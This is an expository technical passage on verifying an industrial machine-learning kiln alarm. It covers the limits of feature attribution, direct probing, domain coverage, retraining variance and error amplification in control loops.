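*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that an engineer cannot generally infer from a SHAP value of +0.4 for $T_1$ that raising $T_1$ will raise the score, or from a value of zero for $T_2$ that changing $T_2$ will have no effect.

Their main theorem applies to attribution methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A complete method has local accuracy, meaning that its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the reference. When a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, a linear method bases each input's attribution only on that input's function.

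The theorem also assumes that the input can take values outside the neighbourhood in question and that some of the reference data lie there. The set of models that training could have produced must include models that combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this last condition.

Suppose the engineer then has to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "the output rises with this input" and "the output falls", using only the attribution. Let $p_0$ be the chance of deciding correctly when the first is true, and $p_1$ the chance when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

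$$p_0 + p_1 \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin achieves a total of 1, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee to do better.

Two models with temperature as their only input can have the same attribution but respond differently to small changes near the case being explained. Suppose the reference is 200 °C and the case is 210 °C. The first model's score rises by 0.04 per degree throughout. The second's rises by 0.06 per degree up to 208 °C and then falls by 0.04 per degree. Both scores are 0 at the reference and 0.4 at the case, so both attributions are 0.4, but near 210 °C the first score is rising and the second is falling. The proof similarly adjusts the model outside the neighbourhood until the attribution takes any desired value.

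The theorem concerns the worst case over a large set of models, so it doesn't make every attribution wrong. The plant has only one model, and training may seldom produce one shaped like the worst case. The theorem also doesn't apply to linear models, whose slopes follow directly from their SHAP values, or to the use of SHAP values as contributions.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They moved inputs up or down by as much as 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the networks' outputs changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all the methods were close to random on images.

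Part of this result probably comes from how they tested the direction of the response. They predicted a rise whenever the attribution was above a threshold. For a linear model, a SHAP value is positive when the slope is positive and the reading is above average, or when the slope is negative and the reading is below average. If readings fall above and below average equally often, the SHAP value's sign matches the slope's only half the time. SHAP would then do no better than chance on this test even for a linear model, where it contains all the information needed. The other test, of whether the output was sensitive to an input at all, used only the size of the attribution and doesn't have this problem.

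*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. It also gives a positive result for attributions that treat the group as a unit. The kiln's thermocouples are such a group, but a joint attribution would hide drift in a single thermocouple.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. The question "would a 10 °C fall in $T_2$ alone set off the alarm in this case?" takes one run to answer. For very small changes, the gradient also gives a reliable answer.

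If the size of the change is unknown, the engineer can try random sizes. Suppose the score can't change by more than $L$ per degree. A response of size $\epsilon$ somewhere in a range of $W$ degrees must then build up over at least $\epsilon/L$ of them, so $n$ random runs will all miss it with probability at most

$$\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{L\,W}\right)^{n}.$$

Bilodeau and colleagues give an informal version with $2\epsilon$, which fits a response that rises and falls again within the range. Lowering $T_2$ by up to 10 °C raises the kiln score by up to 0.4, at no more than 0.10 per degree. The probability of missing this response in all ten runs is $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%. Seeing a response in any run proves that one exists, which cannot be proved from a SHAP value.

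The number of runs needed grows quickly when several inputs change together. In an example by Bilodeau and colleagues with ten inputs, it takes roughly 20,000 runs, or 20 seconds at a millisecond per run, to have more than a 90% chance of detecting whether a 5% change moves the output by over 1%. At that speed, trying every combination of 21 values for each input would take more than 500 years.

The calculation also needs a value for $L$. The supplier of a sealed model would have to provide it, because an estimate from samples can be too low, as with CLEVER. A decision tree's output has jumps, so no such $L$ exists for it. Direct runs can still find failures in a tree, but finding none can't rule out a failure between the tested points.

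### From tested cases to the operating domain

ISO's draft 24029-3 warns that relevance analysis, which examines the influence of inputs on an output, is "valid for one input at a time". In that phrase, "input" means a whole case, such as one row of readings. The draft notes that results can vary widely between cases, which makes them hard to generalise when there are many readings. People also have to interpret each result, and generalising from their interpretations amplifies any bias they have.

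Collecting more explanations doesn't necessarily help. The gradient for $T_2$ is zero at 96.6% of the kiln's normal readings, because the thermocouples agree to within 6 °C. An engineer could inspect a hundred typical cases and find only three or four in which $T_2$ had any effect. Hooker and Mentch describe the general problem that a model may contain a threshold far from all the recorded data. Local methods will then show low sensitivity everywhere, even though the output can change a great deal when an input crosses the threshold.

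*Coverage* describes how much of the operating domain the tested cases reach. The usual approach is to divide the domain into regions and test enough cases in each. For the kiln, the regions could combine temperature, flow and the state of the instruments. If $w_r$ is the share of operating time that the plant spends in region $r$, and $p_r$ is the failure rate there, the overall failure rate is

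$$p = \sum_r w_r\,p_r.$$

An overall false-alarm rate can be acceptable even when the rate in one region is too high. Suppose the kiln spends 95% of its time around 200 °C with average flow, where noise sets off the alarm about twice in a million readings. It spends the other 5% in the hotter region of the examined case, where the rate is about 18 per 10,000. The overall rate is then about 0.9 per 10,000, which is within the specification's limit of 1. If the plant takes on a new product and runs hot 20% of the time, the same alarm's overall rate rises to about 3.6 per 10,000.

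The draft gives a similar example, in which a shift in the proportions of male and female speakers changes a speech-recognition system's performance. It also requires testers to justify how they divide the domain, so that the division doesn't skew the result. Otherwise, a supplier could hide the hot region by merging it with a much larger one.

The sample-size limits for a clean result apply to each region separately. To show that 16 regions all meet the kiln's limit, a tester needs 30,000 draws without a failure in each, or 480,000 in total. These take eight minutes if the model responds in a millisecond. The number of regions is a bigger problem, since dividing each of ten inputs into four bands creates over a million regions. It is more practical to base regions on distinctions that matter at the plant, such as heating versus cooling, product grade, and whether instruments were recently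 calibrated or are overdue.

Within a region, testers can look for cases close to the decision boundary, where a small change is most likely to alter the label. If both thermocouples read 217.5 °C and the flow is 60, the kiln score is 0.9, and ordinary noise sets off the alarm in about 11% of draws, about 60 times the rate in the examined case. Attributions need particular care near the boundary. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that continuous attribution methods, including SHAP, can fail there to show which change would alter the decision.

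Cases near the boundary help testers find failures, but they can't provide an overall failure rate because testers chose them for being fragile. Testing near the boundary also misses failures in which the model is confidently wrong. For example, when the readings from both thermocouples freeze, the input doesn't look close to an alarm, however hot the kiln gets. Testers can find such cases only by starting from events at the plant.

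Some conditions will remain outside the tested domain. The draft allows a system to handle them by detecting unfamiliar inputs and handing control to an operator, and the robustness assessment can then cover the detector. The kiln's detector would need to flag a large gap between the thermocouple readings. The filter described earlier could work well for this because it rejects those gaps, although that also makes it a poor test generator.

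### From one model to its replacement

Two models can be equally accurate on ordinary data and still respond differently to the same fault. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI*, argue that robustness is therefore a property of the whole set of models that fit the data about equally well. They offer this as part of a conceptual framework, without an experiment. More direct evidence comes from Hooker and Mentch, who trained 100 neural networks on correlated data and found that predictions varied between networks much more away from the data than near it. Faults often push readings away from the data a model was trained on.

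The retrained kiln alarm from the section on explanations shows how a test result can change. This alarm splits the temperature term equally between $T_1$ and $T_2$.

| Test in the examined case | Original alarm | Retrained alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Rise in $T_2$ alone that sets off the alarm | 10 °C | 8.3 °C |
| Fall in $T_2$ alone that sets off the alarm | 10 °C | 12.5 °C |
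| Minimal perturbation, in process standard deviations | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The minimal perturbation has improved, so a supplier could truthfully report that the new version is more robust. But if $T_2$ drifts upwards by 1 °C a week, the false alarm now comes after a little over eight weeks instead of ten. Ignoring noise, a plant that recalibrates every nine weeks would get a false alarm at these readings with the new version but not with the old one.

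The engineer can estimate how much this matters by training several versions and running the same fault tests on each. The draft lists *bootstrap resampling* as one way to retrain the model. It makes slightly different training sets by drawing records at random from the original data, with repeats allowed. If every version passes by a wide margin, the next one probably will too. If the results vary a lot, a pass is weak evidence about the training method and applies only to the version tested.

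The version that the plant installs needs its own test. If a project re-evaluates the network later, the draft requires it to repeat the original verification and validation and to document how the network and the domain have changed. If a network continues to learn in use, testers must assess each update on old data as well as new. Otherwise, a kiln model that has adapted to a summer of hot firings could pass on recent data even though it no longer handles cooler firings well.

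### From one output to a control loop

The tests described so far change an input and record the output, while the rest of the plant stays the same. In a *control loop*, the output affects the process and the process supplies the next input, so an error can grow, shrink or show up in a different instrument's readings.

Suppose a controller adjusts the kiln's burner to keep $T_1$ at 210 °C. If $T_1$ starts to read 10 °C low, the controller heats the kiln until $T_1$ reads 210 again. The kiln is then really at 220 °C, as $T_2$ shows. The values in the table are for a constant flow of 60 and no noise.

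| Error in $T_1$ | Score while the kiln stays at 210 °C | Score after the controller responds | Kiln's real temperature by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C low | 0.60 (silent) | 1.00 (alarm) | 220 °C |
| 8 °C high | 1.12 (alarm) | 0.80 (silent) | 202 °C |

A test on recorded data gives the wrong answer in both rows. In one row, it misses the alarm that sounds when the kiln overheats. In the other, it predicts a lasting alarm, but the alarm stops once the controller has cooled the kiln, and the plant keeps firing its products 8 °C too cold.

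Errors can also build up from one step to the next. Let $e_t$ be the error in the process at step $t$. If a fraction $a$ of it carries over to the next step, and the model adds a new error $b$ each time, then

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + b.$$

When $a$ is between −1 and 1, the error settles at $b/(1-a)$. A model that is always 1 °C too high produces a final error of 2 °C if $a$ is 0.5, and 10 °C if $a$ is 0.9. If $a$ is −0.5, the loop partly corrects the error, which settles at 0.67 °C. If $a$ is 1 or more, the error grows until something else stops it. A test of single outputs would give the same result in all these cases, because the model's own error is always 1 °C.

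The loop amplifies noise less than bias. If the new errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the process error settles at $\sigma/\sqrt{1-a^2}$. With $a$ at 0.9, this is 2.3 times $\sigma$, whereas a constant error grows tenfold. A noise test in the loop would therefore be a poor guide to the effect of drift, as it was for the alarm alone.

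Local robustness can support a claim about the loop, but only with more information. If $|a| < 1$ and the model's error stays within $b$ for every input that the process visits, including those from any unusual states that the error itself creates, then the process error can't settle above $b/(1-|a|)$. The engineer has to establish $a$ from the plant or a simulation.

The draft standard uses *reachability* to mean whether a system in a loop can get into a specified set of states. Testing this requires sequences in which each input depends on the previous output. Recorded data can't supply them, because the plant was responding to the outputs it received at the time. The tester therefore needs a simulation or a controlled trial.

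Even then, random testing can miss a rare sequence that leads to a dangerous state, and according to the draft, the probability of missing one is hard to estimate. The draft recommends statistical methods for this purpose only when the model has few enough outputs and the tester can run enough sequences to cover the possibilities. A controller that sets one burner might meet both conditions, but one that adjusts dozens of valves at once probably wouldn't.
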